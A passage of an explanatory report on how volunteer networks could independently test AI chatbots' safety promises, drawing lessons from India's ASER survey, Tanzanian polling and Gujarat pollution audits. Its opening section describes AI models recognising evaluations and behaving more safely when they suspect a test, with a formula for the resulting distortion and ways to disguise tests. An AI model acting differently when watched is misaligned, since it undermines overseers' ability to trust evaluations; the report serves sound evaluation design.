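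The problem was worse by February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which had tested early versions, saw the model openly recognise tests so often that it thought it could learn little from them about the model's real tendencies without substantial further work. In July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore. They describe behaviour that undermines oversight, including test recognition, as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and call for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested.

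How far recognition distorts a result depends on four quantities:

real failure rate − measured failure rate = (r − q) × (a − b)

Here r is the share of tests the model correctly classifies as tests, and q is the share of ordinary conversations it misclassifies as tests. Its failure rate is a when it classifies a conversation as ordinary and b when it classifies one as a test. If r is 60%, q is 10%, a is 10% and b is 2%, the test will measure a failure rate of 5.2%, while users experience 9.2%. If the classification makes no difference to the model's behaviour, a equals b and the two rates are the same, however many tests the model recognises.

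Whether a model recognizes a test matters more for some claims than for others. A model that suspects a test might be more careful about a message that mentions self-harm. It can't correct a wrong voting deadline if it doesn't know the right one, although it might search more thoroughly. Its suspicion may have no effect on a parental alert that depends on separate software.

### Making a test look ordinary

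Volunteers can remove many of the clues. They can use the normal app with its default settings, start with everyday requests, make typing mistakes and leave out facts that a real person wouldn't think to mention. They can also spread the scripts over many accounts. More than half the prompts on Common Sense Media's two long-running accounts were serious enough to need a crisis resource, which would be true of hardly any real teenager's account.

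A network can check whether its scripts pass for real conversations before it starts testing. It could pair each script with a real conversation donated by a user, then ask people and a model from another developer to pick out the test. The scripts are realistic enough if these judges are right about half the time, but need rewriting if they are right 90% of the time.

Testers can also run each script in a stiff version and a natural one. Similar failure rates would suggest that the obvious clues make little difference. If the chatbot fails more often on the natural version, it may have recognized the stiff one as a test, but the new wording may also have changed the meaning. On a few accounts, testers could end by asking the chatbot whether it suspected a test, though its answer may be untrue.

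Some signs of a test will remain, because a new account has no real history and serious disclosures are rare enough that a model may respond to any of them as a possible test. Volunteers can't read a model's internal patterns as Anthropic did, so they should assume that the failure rate they measure on sensitive topics is, if anything, too low. A failure they find is still good evidence, because a model is unlikely to behave worse when it detects a test.

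The developer might also recognise the testers. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. There is no sign that an AI developer has done anything similar to volunteers, but a network can guard against it cheaply by never mentioning some accounts to the company and comparing their results with those of the accounts the company knows about.

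### Permission to test

Realistic testing often breaks a product's terms of service. OpenAI's terms have prohibited automated extraction of replies and attempts to bypass safeguards, and an adult who registers as a 13-year-old gives a false age. A network can automate its tests through the developer interface, but the app that people actually use may forbid automation.

The usual penalty for a tester is losing the account. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen more than once after he showed that its image generator could produce near-copies of film scenes. A ban halfway through a round of testing would leave gaps in the results, and the accounts most likely to be banned are those sending the most alarming messages.

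In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy that asks developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would commit a developer not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those people's accounts from suspension. Since a developer can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, the paper suggests letting universities or other trusted bodies vouch for testers, or giving banned researchers a fair and independent appeal.

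Developers have adopted parts of this. OpenAI and Anthropic both have disclosure policies that protect good-faith research into security flaws, but a wrong voting deadline or a missing alert isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, published standard safe-harbour wording for AI research. The wording protects testers only if the product's owner has adopted it.

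The broadest promise is in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing people's data. The company can ask an evaluator to delay publication, normally for no more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed the chapter, and Meta refused to. The promise is meant for evaluators the company has given access to, so a network should apply as an organisation and ask in writing whether its volunteers' ordinary accounts count as access.

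European law gives testers limited help. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data only from very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated. It doesn't create a general right to test chatbots with fictional accounts, and national laws on computer misuse vary.

In the United States, the main legal worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against hacking. In 2020, a federal court in Washington, D.C., ruled in a case about researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination by creating fake job-seeker accounts. It found that breaking a site's terms of service would not by itself violate the act. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in another case in 2021, and since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research.

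A company can still sue for breach of contract. X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how the group had collected data for reports criticizing the platform. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even a successful defense takes money and time that a volunteer doesn't have, so the network should own the test accounts, get legal advice in each country and accept liability itself.

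### What each tester should record

*FLARE-AI* reports that developers say that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and the user's location, which can determine which laws apply. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the paper ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. Only three allow anonymous reports, so the network should file reports under its own name to protect its volunteers.

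For every run, including those that fail or break off, the tester should record:

- the date, start and end times, and time zone
- the product, the route (app, website or developer interface) and the app's version number
- the model name and mode on the screen, and any notice that another model has taken over
- the account's plan, registered age, country, language and creation date
- settings such as memory, web search and parental controls, with the time of any change
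- what the account had been used for before
- the full conversation, with sources, pop-ups and information panels
- any alert on a second device, with its arrival time

A screen recording captures most of this with little effort. If the product allows it, the tester can also download the account's history, which provides a second copy from the developer's own servers.

The network can prove later that it hasn't edited the files by publishing a hash of each one on the day of the test. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing even one comma produces a different string. The network can therefore keep the conversations private and still let anyone check them afterwards.

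### Noticing a change or a swap

The product may change while the model name on screen stays the same. Asking the chatbot which model it is doesn't help much, because models often get this wrong. Testers can detect changes better by repeating a few harmless control questions.

Suppose that each week testers open 20 new conversations with a chatbot and ask it to name an animal in each. One week it says "otter" 12 times, and the next week three times. To see whether chance could explain the drop, the testers pool all 40 replies, split them at random into two groups of 20, and repeat the split 1,000 times. Only about eight of the splits would produce a gap at least that large, so something has probably changed. But with a dozen control questions, a gap like this will sometimes appear by chance, so the testers should run the questions again before announcing anything.

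*Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, used a more sensitive version of this method on companies that sell access to Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the models' weights, the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave replies that differed detectably from the original model's. A company might have compressed the model to save money or changed its settings, and the test can't always show which. The weights of the models behind Claude and ChatGPT aren't public, so volunteers can detect only that those products have changed since an earlier test.

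Testers also can't assume that a change in a product is for the worse. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. GPT-4 had switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime", and it had probably never been checking whether the numbers were prime. A test that included non-prime numbers would have shown that it was poor at the task both times.

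If the control questions show that the product changed partway through a round, the network should report the results from before and after the change separately, because a combined failure rate would describe neither version.

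## Answering a developer who disputes the result

Two Indian education ministers dismissed ASER in parliament, but government documents continued to cite it. Its organisers could answer most of the technical complaints from material they had already published. Before a developer sees any result, a network that tests AI products will also need to publish the material it would use to answer such complaints.

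### Why outsiders believe ASER

ASER Centre designed its sampling in consultation with the Indian Statistical Institute and took advice from the government's statistics office. An official who calls the sampling amateurish is criticising a plan that official statisticians helped to shape. Volunteers may not follow the plan, so the checks on their work matter too. ASER Centre's *Annual Status of Education Report (ASER) and National Achievement Survey (NAS)* (2018) reports that staff monitored or rechecked 54.6% of villages that year.

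ASER Centre has also kept its method much the same. The reading test has had the same structure since 2005 and the arithmetic test since 2007, and volunteers go out at the same time each school year. If ASER Centre redesigned its test every year, critics could accuse it of looking for the version that gave the result it wanted. It has made some changes, such as moving to a newer census list in 2016 and skipping childless households from 2022, but it dates each one and warns readers not to compare districts whose boundaries have moved.

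ASER's report prints the test next to the results, so a sceptical reader can see what the children were asked to read. Researchers can get the data on request. The government's survey, the NAS, was less open. According to ASER Centre, by December 2018 the organisers of the 2017 NAS had released sample questions but not the test, and had given no margins of error for state or district averages. ASER Centre runs a rival survey, but Johnson and Parrado also found that the NAS questions were secret. ASER itself printed margins of error only for divisions, which are groups of districts.

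ASER Centre doesn't rank states because the order depends on the grade and subject chosen, but some politicians still use its data to do so. According to The News Minute's *Tamil Nadu to conduct education assessment survey amid criticism*, a politician named Annamalai cited ASER data in early 2025 to claim that Tamil Nadu lagged behind Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. If he meant reading, he was comparing Tamil with Hindi, and ASER Centre says its test can't be used for that. The state's education minister responded by questioning ASER's credibility and announcing a state survey of a million pupils. Yet the ASER report had found significant improvement in Tamil Nadu, according to The South First's *Tamil Nadu Minister Anbil Mahesh questions external surveys* (2025). A network can't prevent this kind of misuse, but it can at least print a warning with its results to show that the comparison isn't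 its own.

### The case against ASER

Rajya Sabha's *Standard of learning in Government schools in rural areas* (2013) records the education minister, M.M. Pallam Raju, telling the upper house of parliament in February 2013 that ASER was "a cursory assessment", while the government's own survey used "a rigorous research methodology" and had found improvement. In Lok Sabha's *Dissimilarity Between ASER Report and NCERT Study* (2015), his successor, Smriti Irani, told the lower house that ASER covered very little of the curriculum, tested children in unfamiliar surroundings and left "immense scope for subjectivity" in its sampling. She also complained that it reported what students couldn't do.

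The point about the curriculum is true, but ASER Centre never meant the survey to cover it. Irani was wrong about the sampling of villages, which ASER Centre draws at random from the census. Her criticism of the household sampling was stronger, because volunteers don't pick households from a full list.

The argument about surroundings is harder to settle. A representative of ASER told Scroll.in that children are far more comfortable at home, but both this and Irani's view are intuitions. The India Human Development Survey's results agree with ASER's, but it also tested children at home, so it can't show whether the setting matters. The audit in Madhya Pradesh is better evidence because it took place in classrooms, and pupils still did far worse than in the official results.

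Irani's last complaint was about emphasis, since the same result can be reported as the share of children who can read or the share who can't. Others similarly complained that ASER was "blaming the children". According to The Wire, ASER replied that it was only holding up a mirror so that citizens could demand better schools.

In another answer to parliament, the Ministry of Human Resource Development was less critical of ASER. D. Purandeswari, a junior minister, said ASER's findings were "not much at variance" with the government's own data.

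The hardest criticism to answer comes from researchers, who say many of the apparent changes in ASER's district scores are noise. Publishing more documents won't fix that. Even so, Johnson and Parrado think analysts can confidently use ASER to compare age groups and grades across the country, because small differences between local partners largely cancel out. ACER's *Citizen-led educational monitoring shows promise* (2015) describes a review that found the data from ASER and similar surveys reliable, but this finding deserves less weight because ACER was also helping such organisations build their skills.

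### Twaweza and the Tanzanian statistics law

Twaweza, the organisation behind Uwezo, got into much worse trouble in Tanzania, though over opinion polling rather than its reading tests. On 5 July 2018 it published two reports from Sauti za Wananchi, its mobile-phone survey. President John Magufuli's approval fell in the polls from 96% in 2016 to 55% in April 2018, according to The Chanzo's *Aidan Eyakuze to Step Down As Twaweza’s Executive Director After a Decade* (2025). The Chanzo is a Tanzanian news outlet that Twaweza has supported.

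On 9 July, the state commission that licenses research gave Twaweza seven days to explain why it should not face legal action for running a survey without a permit. In the passages quoted in The Citizen's *Tanzania's Twaweza in trouble as Costech claims recent survey was uncertified* (2018), the commission discusses registration and does not claim that the 55% figure was wrong.

Two weeks later, immigration officers questioned Twaweza's director, Aidan Eyakuze, and told him they were investigating his citizenship. He handed over his passport on 24 July, according to the Court of Appeal of Tanzania's *Eyakuze vs Commissioner General of Tanzania Immigration Service & Others* (2020). Twaweza's statement, reprinted in Sauti Kubwa's *Magufuli regime takes reprisals against Twaweza for releasing reports* (2018), gives the date as 1 August and adds that officials stopped him from travelling on an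 emergency document. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, a connection with the poll. Eyakuze lost in the High Court, but in December 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the authorities had no justification for still holding the passport. It gave them 60 days to finish the investigation, and he got the passport back in February 2021.

Tanzania's 2018 statistics bill had its first reading on 29 June, six days before Twaweza published its poll, so it was not introduced in response to the published poll. That date comes from LHRC's *Status of Restrictive Provisions in the New Statistics Amendments of 2019* (2019), an analysis by a Tanzanian human rights group. A 2015 law had already made it a crime to publish false official statistics. The amendment passed on 10 September 2018, Parliament of Tanzania's *The Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) (No.3) Act, 2018* (2018), banned anyone from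 publishing any statistical information without the approval of the government's chief statistician. It separately banned information "intended to invalidate, distort or discredit official statistics". Anyone whose findings differed from the official ones had to consult the statistics bureau before publishing them. The penalty was a fine of at least ten million shillings, at least three years in prison, or both.

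Tanzania's finance minister, Philip Mpango, said the changes to the country's statistics law would ensure accurate data and wouldn't restrict free speech (Above Whispers, *Tanzania Defends Changing Its Statistics Law*, 2018). The World Bank (2018) called the changes "out of line with international standards" and later withheld up to $50 million meant for Tanzania's statistical work.

Tanzania's parliament reversed the main restrictions with the *Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) (No. 3) Act, 2019*, dated 30 June. According to Human Rights Watch's *Tanzania Drops Threat of Prison Over Publishing Independent Statistics* (2019), the amended law gives everyone the right to collect and publish statistics and removes the criminal penalty for doing so. The World Bank's decision to withhold funds probably helped bring about the change. In The Citizen's *It is no longer a crime to publish statistics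 in Tanzania* (2019), the opposition politician Zitto Kabwe complains that parliament ignored the opposition's objections in 2018 and listened only when the bank withheld the money.

Twaweza's good relations with the government over education hadn't protected it, even though officials had used Uwezo's results and Twaweza sat on the task force for a national learning assessment. An AI company can't confiscate passports as a government can, but it can challenge a network's paperwork instead of its figures, as the research commission did. A network should therefore have its ethics approval, research permits and legal advice on file before it publishes.

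### Untypical prompts and pretend users

A developer's most natural reply is that real customers don't talk to its product the way the testers did. This is a good objection if the disputed claim is about how often something happens to users, because only the developer knows the real mix of conversations.

Sometimes the network can show that the mix of topics doesn't matter. Suppose a developer claims that 95% of replies to people in crisis are safe, and the network finds 91% on substance use, 82% on eating disorders and 70% on depression. The developer may say that few users write about depression. But the overall rate is an average of the three, weighted by how common each topic is, so it can't exceed 91% even if every user writes about substance use. If the margins of error are small enough and the topics cover the whole claim, no mix could produce a rate of 95%. If one topic had scored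 98%, the mix would matter, and the network should ask the developer to publish its own mix.

Testers who pose as teenagers raise a separate problem, because the product may treat their accounts differently from those of real teenagers. OpenAI made this kind of argument about both its parental alerts and its age estimates. The objection is valid whenever a feature depends on time or on an account's history.

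If a developer says that a test may have been flawed, the network can give it the account names and exact times once testing is over. The developer can then check whether the accounts were properly linked, whether its system flagged the conversation and whether it sent an alert. The teenagers are fictional, so sharing these details with the testers' consent reveals little private information, although the next round will need new accounts. If the developer has all this information and still says only that the test "may" have been flawed, readers can reasonably give its objection less weight.

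### Hostile tests and small samples

A developer is right to object if testers search for failures and then present the result as what an ordinary customer can expect. The objection is weaker if the developer has claimed that the product resists attacks.

Testers can record which message produced each failure, so that readers can judge how much pressure was applied. Suppose that in 200 conversations, the model fails at the first reply in four, after one follow-up in ten more, and only after five attempts in another 46. The failure rate is 2%, 7% or 30%, depending on how persistent the user is. All three figures belong in the report, and a headline with only the 30% figure would mislead.

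The company may also object that 600 test conversations are too few compared with the hundreds of millions it handles. This is mostly wrong, because the margin of error depends on the number of conversations sampled and hardly at all on their share of the total. A random sample of 600 from a billion conversations is about as informative as a random sample of 600 from a million. For the same reason, ASER can visit 600 households in every rural district, regardless of the district's size. The developer has a much stronger objection if the 600 replies came from only a few scripts, or if the confidence interval includes the figure the developer claimed.

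Adding conversations to a test until an unclear result becomes clear makes false accusations more likely. Suppose the developer's claim is exactly true, and the network analyses its results after each of five equal batches, stopping as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. It will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. The network should therefore decide the size of the test in advance. If it then needs more evidence, it can run a fresh round of a fixed size and publish the result, whatever it is.

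### When the testers have a cause

Campaigners choose the product, the questions, the standard and the day of publication, and they can leave out any test the product passes without saying so. That can do a lot of damage even if every published result is reported accurately. If a group tests 20 true claims, with a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting each one, it has a 64% chance of contradicting at least one. Readers who see only that result can't tell that it was probably due to chance. The objection is therefore valid when testers don't publish a full list of what they tested.

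But a tester's motive is not evidence that a recording is false. Bad reading scores help Pratham make the case for its reading programmes, but an official can still check whether a child can read the story. Twaweza's earlier poll had put Magufuli's approval at 96%, so it is hard to attribute the later 55% only to hostility.

Hiding product names from scorers helps reduce bias when a test compares several companies. When it covers only one, the network could let the developer nominate someone to score a random sample of the replies alongside the network's own scorers. If the two sides agree on nearly all of them, the developer can't easily blame the result on bias. The network should also disclose any funding that could create a conflict of interest.

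### An objection that was right

A dispute about AI tools for legal research shows how a fair objection can improve a test. In May 2024, researchers at Stanford and Yale published *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of AI tools that answer lawyers' questions. The companies selling these tools had advertised that they avoided the invented citations chatbots were notorious for. The researchers registered their plan in advance and asked each product just over 200 questions.

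The comparison was uneven because the researchers tested LexisNexis's main research tool, but for Thomson Reuters they used Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on a narrower collection of legal guidance. They said Thomson Reuters had not given them access to the closer equivalent, Westlaw's research assistant. After critics objected, the company provided access, and the researchers released a revised study within weeks.

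Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool gave false answers, or cited sources that didn't support what it said, about 33% of the time, compared with about 17% for LexisNexis. The critics were right that the comparison needed correcting, but the correction made Thomson Reuters look worse. The company still disputed the result, saying that customers rarely asked some of the kinds of question in the study and that its internal tests had found about 90% accuracy. The first point could be true, but readers couldn't judge the second without seeing the company's own questions and answers.

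### From the plan to the correction

Before testing starts, the network should file its plan with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework, which dates the file and can keep it hidden until a chosen day. The plan should include the exact wording of the developer's promise, the scripts, the number of runs, the pass rule and the result that would contradict the promise. The network gives the developer the definitions in advance but withholds the scripts until testing is over. If the network has to depart from the plan, perhaps because the developer has moved a setting, it should record the reason and the date.

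A second team should then repeat a random sample of the work without knowing the first team's results. It should rescore some of the recorded replies, both passes and failures, and run some of the scripts on new accounts. If the two teams' scores agree but the new conversations turn out differently, the scoring guide is probably fine and the problem lies in the product, the accounts or the way testers ran the scripts.

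The two teams' pass rates won't match exactly. Take a test in which 88% of replies pass and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, as in the earlier example. The variance between runs of the same script is then 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.7, or about 0.074. If the second team repeats 30 scripts five times each, and the first team also ran each of them five times, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.074 ÷ 150) = about 0.031

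The margin of error is about ±6 points, so a difference of four points would be no cause for alarm. A difference of 15 points would need to be explained before the network published anything.

Next, the testers should send the developer the transcripts, times and account details, with a deadline for its reply. Ten working days seems reasonable for a missing crisis alert, because families are relying on the alert in the meantime. A security flaw that criminals could exploit may justify a longer deadline. This review can also give the testers information they lack. Common Sense Media learned about OpenAI's three-hour delay only because it had shown the company a draft.

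The developer must not have a veto over publication. Tanzania's 2018 law required both consultation and approval, and a network can accept only the first. If the developer proves a factual error, the network should correct it. If the developer only disagrees with the standard, the network should print the developer's reply beside the result. If the developer says it has fixed the problem, testers should rerun a random part of the test and publish both the old and new results with their dates.

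The published report should list every promise the network tested, including those the product kept, and give the number of runs planned, completed, passed and failed for each. "The alert failed 12 times" could describe 12 attempts or 1,200. The summary should mention the passes too, because parents need to know which protections work and because doing so answers Irani's complaint about ASER.

Mistakes will still get through. When one does, the network should put a dated correction at the top of the report, keep the original figure visible, and send the correction to the developer and every journalist who received the first version. If the mistake could change a pass or fail verdict on a promise, the network should withdraw that verdict at once, even if the recalculation takes another week.

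## Costs, funding and independence

Testing a child for ASER costs about 200 rupees, or about $2.35 at the late-2024 exchange rate. A network testing AI products wouldn't have to send people to 18,000 villages, but it would need lawyers, clinicians and a paid coordinator. It would also have to raise the money without letting funders influence the results.

### What ASER costs

ASER Centre also estimates that surveying a district costs 150,000 rupees, or about $1,765. For the 605 districts surveyed in 2024, that gives a national total of 91 million rupees, or about $1.1 million. The total is higher when calculated at 200 rupees per child. ASER Centre says it tests about 700,000 children in a typical year, which would cost 140 million rupees, or about $1.6 million.

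Testing 700,000 children in 605 districts works out at nearly 1,160 per district, but the totals would match if volunteers tested 750. The 700,000 may be out of date, since families have become smaller. The district cost figure comes from an appeal to donors and may leave out central costs such as writing the test and analysing the results. On either estimate, the survey is very cheap for its size.

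This is largely because volunteers receive only travel and food expenses. In 2024, about 25,500 of them worked roughly five days each, including training. Paying them an assumed wage of 500 rupees a day would have cost ASER Centre another 64 million rupees, or 46% of the higher estimate and 70% of the lower one.

### Who pays for ASER and Uwezo

Foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals fund ASER, and each report lists its sources of support. Bridgespan's *Changing the Public Discourse on School Learning* names the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, as the main philanthropic funder. Hewlett gave 530 million rupees over ten years (about $8 million at 2018 exchange rates), and a donor that large would be hard to replace. Its giving averaged 53 million rupees a year, or 38% to 58% of the estimated cost of the 2024 survey. Hewlett's actual share of the survey's costs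 could have been quite different, because prices have risen and some of the grant may have paid for ASER Centre's other work.

Hewlett also directly funded Uwezo's surveys in East Africa, and Twaweza, which ran them, received British and Swedish aid. The yearly surveys became irregular after 2015, though it is unclear how much this had to do with money.

Neither ASER Centre nor Bridgespan describes a major funder abandoning ASER, and the gaps in the survey had other causes. Pratham first committed to running the survey for five years, then continued to ten. It paused the national survey in 2015 to reflect, and surveyed only Punjab and Maharashtra, at their governments' request. Since 2016 it has run the basic survey every other year, but the pandemic prevented the 2020 round. ASER Centre telephoned families instead and visited three states in 2021, so it had no national reading results between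 2018 and 2022, when Indian schools closed for months.

The 2022 survey could still show how far reading had changed since 2018, but an AI testing network that missed a year would lose more, because developers might withdraw several of the products it had meant to test before it resumed.

### A budget for four chatbots

Suppose a network tests one promise on four chatbots, using the 40 scripts and 15 runs from the earlier sampling example. That makes 2,400 conversations, which take 400 hours at ten minutes each. If two people each spend three minutes scoring every conversation, scoring takes another 240 hours.

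The table compares doing all of this by hand with automating most of it. In the automated version, people still hold a fifth of the conversations and score about a third of the replies. All prices and workloads are assumptions, and the hourly rate for testers is what their time would cost if the network paid them.

| Item | Assumption | By hand | Mostly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding conversations | $25 an hour | $10,000 | $2,000 |
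| Double scoring | $25 an hour | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Software and AI use | Two weeks of programming at $75 an hour, plus 20 cents per conversation | $0 | $6,500 |
| Writing and checking scripts | Three clinicians, half an hour each per script, at $150 an hour | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Subscriptions | 40 accounts for two months at $20 a month | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Coordination | One person for three months at $7,000 a month | $21,000 | $21,000 |
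| Legal help | 40 hours at $300 an hour | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Expenses, counselling and storage | Lump sum | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | | **$64,600** | **$59,100** |

Automation saves little because the testers' time is only a quarter of the cost. If the testers are unpaid, automating raises the cash needed for the first round from $48,600 to $55,100. But it frees up 480 hours of volunteers' time, and the programming won't need to be repeated in full for the next round.

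Automation saves much more money in a large test. With ten times as many conversations, paying people to hold and score them all would cost $160,000. The automated version would cost about $51,000, including the software, if people still handled the same shares of the work. Automation wouldn't reduce the cost of clinicians, legal advice or coordination in a test of either size.

The more precise design suggested earlier, with 120 scripts run five times each, would keep the total at 2,400 conversations but triple the clinicians' bill, adding $18,000. That is probably a better use of extra money than running more conversations.

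Even with unpaid testers, the test done by hand costs about $20 per conversation, several times what ASER spends per child. ASER spreads its central costs over hundreds of thousands of children, and a network could similarly spread its own by testing more products with the same scripts. Adding a fifth chatbot would cost only about $4,400, including paid testers and subscriptions, unless it raised new legal questions.

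### What professional evaluations cost

The best-documented costs come from tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project led by researchers at Princeton, ran agents 21,730 times on nine standard tests for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. This covers only the use of the models, and the total would have been far higher with the researchers' salaries included.

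Human experts cost much more than AI agents. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared the two on research-engineering tasks. An eight-hour run cost an average of about $123 for an agent and $1,855 for a human expert. The experts made 71 attempts, so their pay alone would have come to about $130,000. These prices are two years old and the agents have changed, but human experts have probably not become cheaper.

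A professional audit of a developer costs even more, roughly $300,000 or more for the most limited level. The volunteer test costs much less, but it covers only one question about four products.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A skilled auditor may still write a favourable report to keep a client. A field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, measured how much this incentive matters. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

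Gujarat required a yearly environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the report to the state's pollution board. An auditor who reported high emissions could easily lose the client to one who didn't.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system, while the researchers and the pollution board made several changes at once for the others. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool, so a plant could not choose its auditor or withhold payment. Independent engineers also repeated the measurements at some plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

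Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more truthfully under the new one. So the improvement can't simply have come from recruiting more honest auditors.

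Plants in the new system also polluted less. The researchers' own survey at the end of the experiment found that these plants' emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Because reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, anyone who read only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made things worse. Better audits of AI companies could similarly make published safety results look worse even as safety improves.

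The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment doesn't establish which change mattered most. The flat fee was also well above what plants normally paid, so auditors could afford to be more thorough. The results therefore don't show that paying AI evaluators from a central pool would be enough if the companies could still choose them.

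Gujarat's pollution board found the evidence convincing enough to adopt random assignment of auditors in 2015. The auditors' job was easier than AI evaluators' in one respect, because they measured emissions against a numerical limit. AI evaluators often have to decide what to measure and how much risk is acceptable, which gives them more room to please a client without reporting a false number.

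### How AI evaluators handle developers' money

METR has generally refused payment from AI companies for its evaluations but has accepted free access to models and computing credits. The companies therefore still control resources that METR needs. Other evaluators, including some that OpenAI uses, accept payment.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to get employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members also got company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Some secrets need protecting, but an evaluator who works in the company's offices and on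 its equipment has a lot to lose if the relationship breaks down.

Anthropic is also paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, to embed evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Acknowledging this doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 researchers and other specialists, sets a stricter standard. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, accept no reward that depends on their findings, and have funding that will continue if the results are unflattering. Accenture seems to fail the first condition because in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to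 use Claude. Accenture could lose far more than an evaluation fee by upsetting Anthropic.

Secrecy about funding can damage trust in even careful work. Epoch AI, which largely confirmed developers' scores when it repeated a science test, also created a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the questions and answers. Epoch didn't disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model's impressive score on the test. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and later admitted that it should have insisted on being more open. People had good reason to ask whether OpenAI had trained o3 on the questions, though there is no public evidence that it did.

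### The White House Accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. They promised internal controls, assessments by outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that it named no auditors.

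The White House announced on 3 December that each company must set up its own safety team and "hire an external auditor" to check its models by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies must also announce a plan for technical controls by then. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by the end of January, when they also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

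These promises are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had examined a model.

The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its auditor, although the published commitment doesn't say who pays. Plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors before the reform. This arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient, though AI auditors won't necessarily falsify results, since a well-known firm has a reputation to protect.

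Auditors have raised this problem too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it helped to design, or agree to examine so little that a good report means hardly anything. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues that rules would also protect careful firms from cheaper competitors that do poor work. Both have an interest in the outcome, but the evidence from Gujarat supports their concern.

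The six companies could copy much of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign auditors by lottery from a list of qualified firms. The list would be short, because few firms can assess the most advanced models, and an expert in biological risks might not be qualified to audit Nvidia. A second firm could repeat a randomly chosen part of each audit.

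Volunteers could do some of this repeat work when an audit covers features of a public product, such as alerts. The company wouldn't need to choose them, pay them or know when they were testing.

### Who could pay for a testing network

Every likely source of money for a volunteer network has a drawback.

| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Can pay before the network has any results | May change priorities or have ties to AI companies |
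| Governments | Can support testing for many years | May cut funding or press for a convenient result |
| Members | No single donor has much power | Income may be small, and members may expect criticism |
| News organisations | Can provide staff and publicity | May compete with AI companies or depend on deals with them |
| Industry levies | Developers pay for checks on their own products | Developers may influence who receives the money |
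| Free credits or access | Saves money on testing | The developer can withdraw it and identify the testers |

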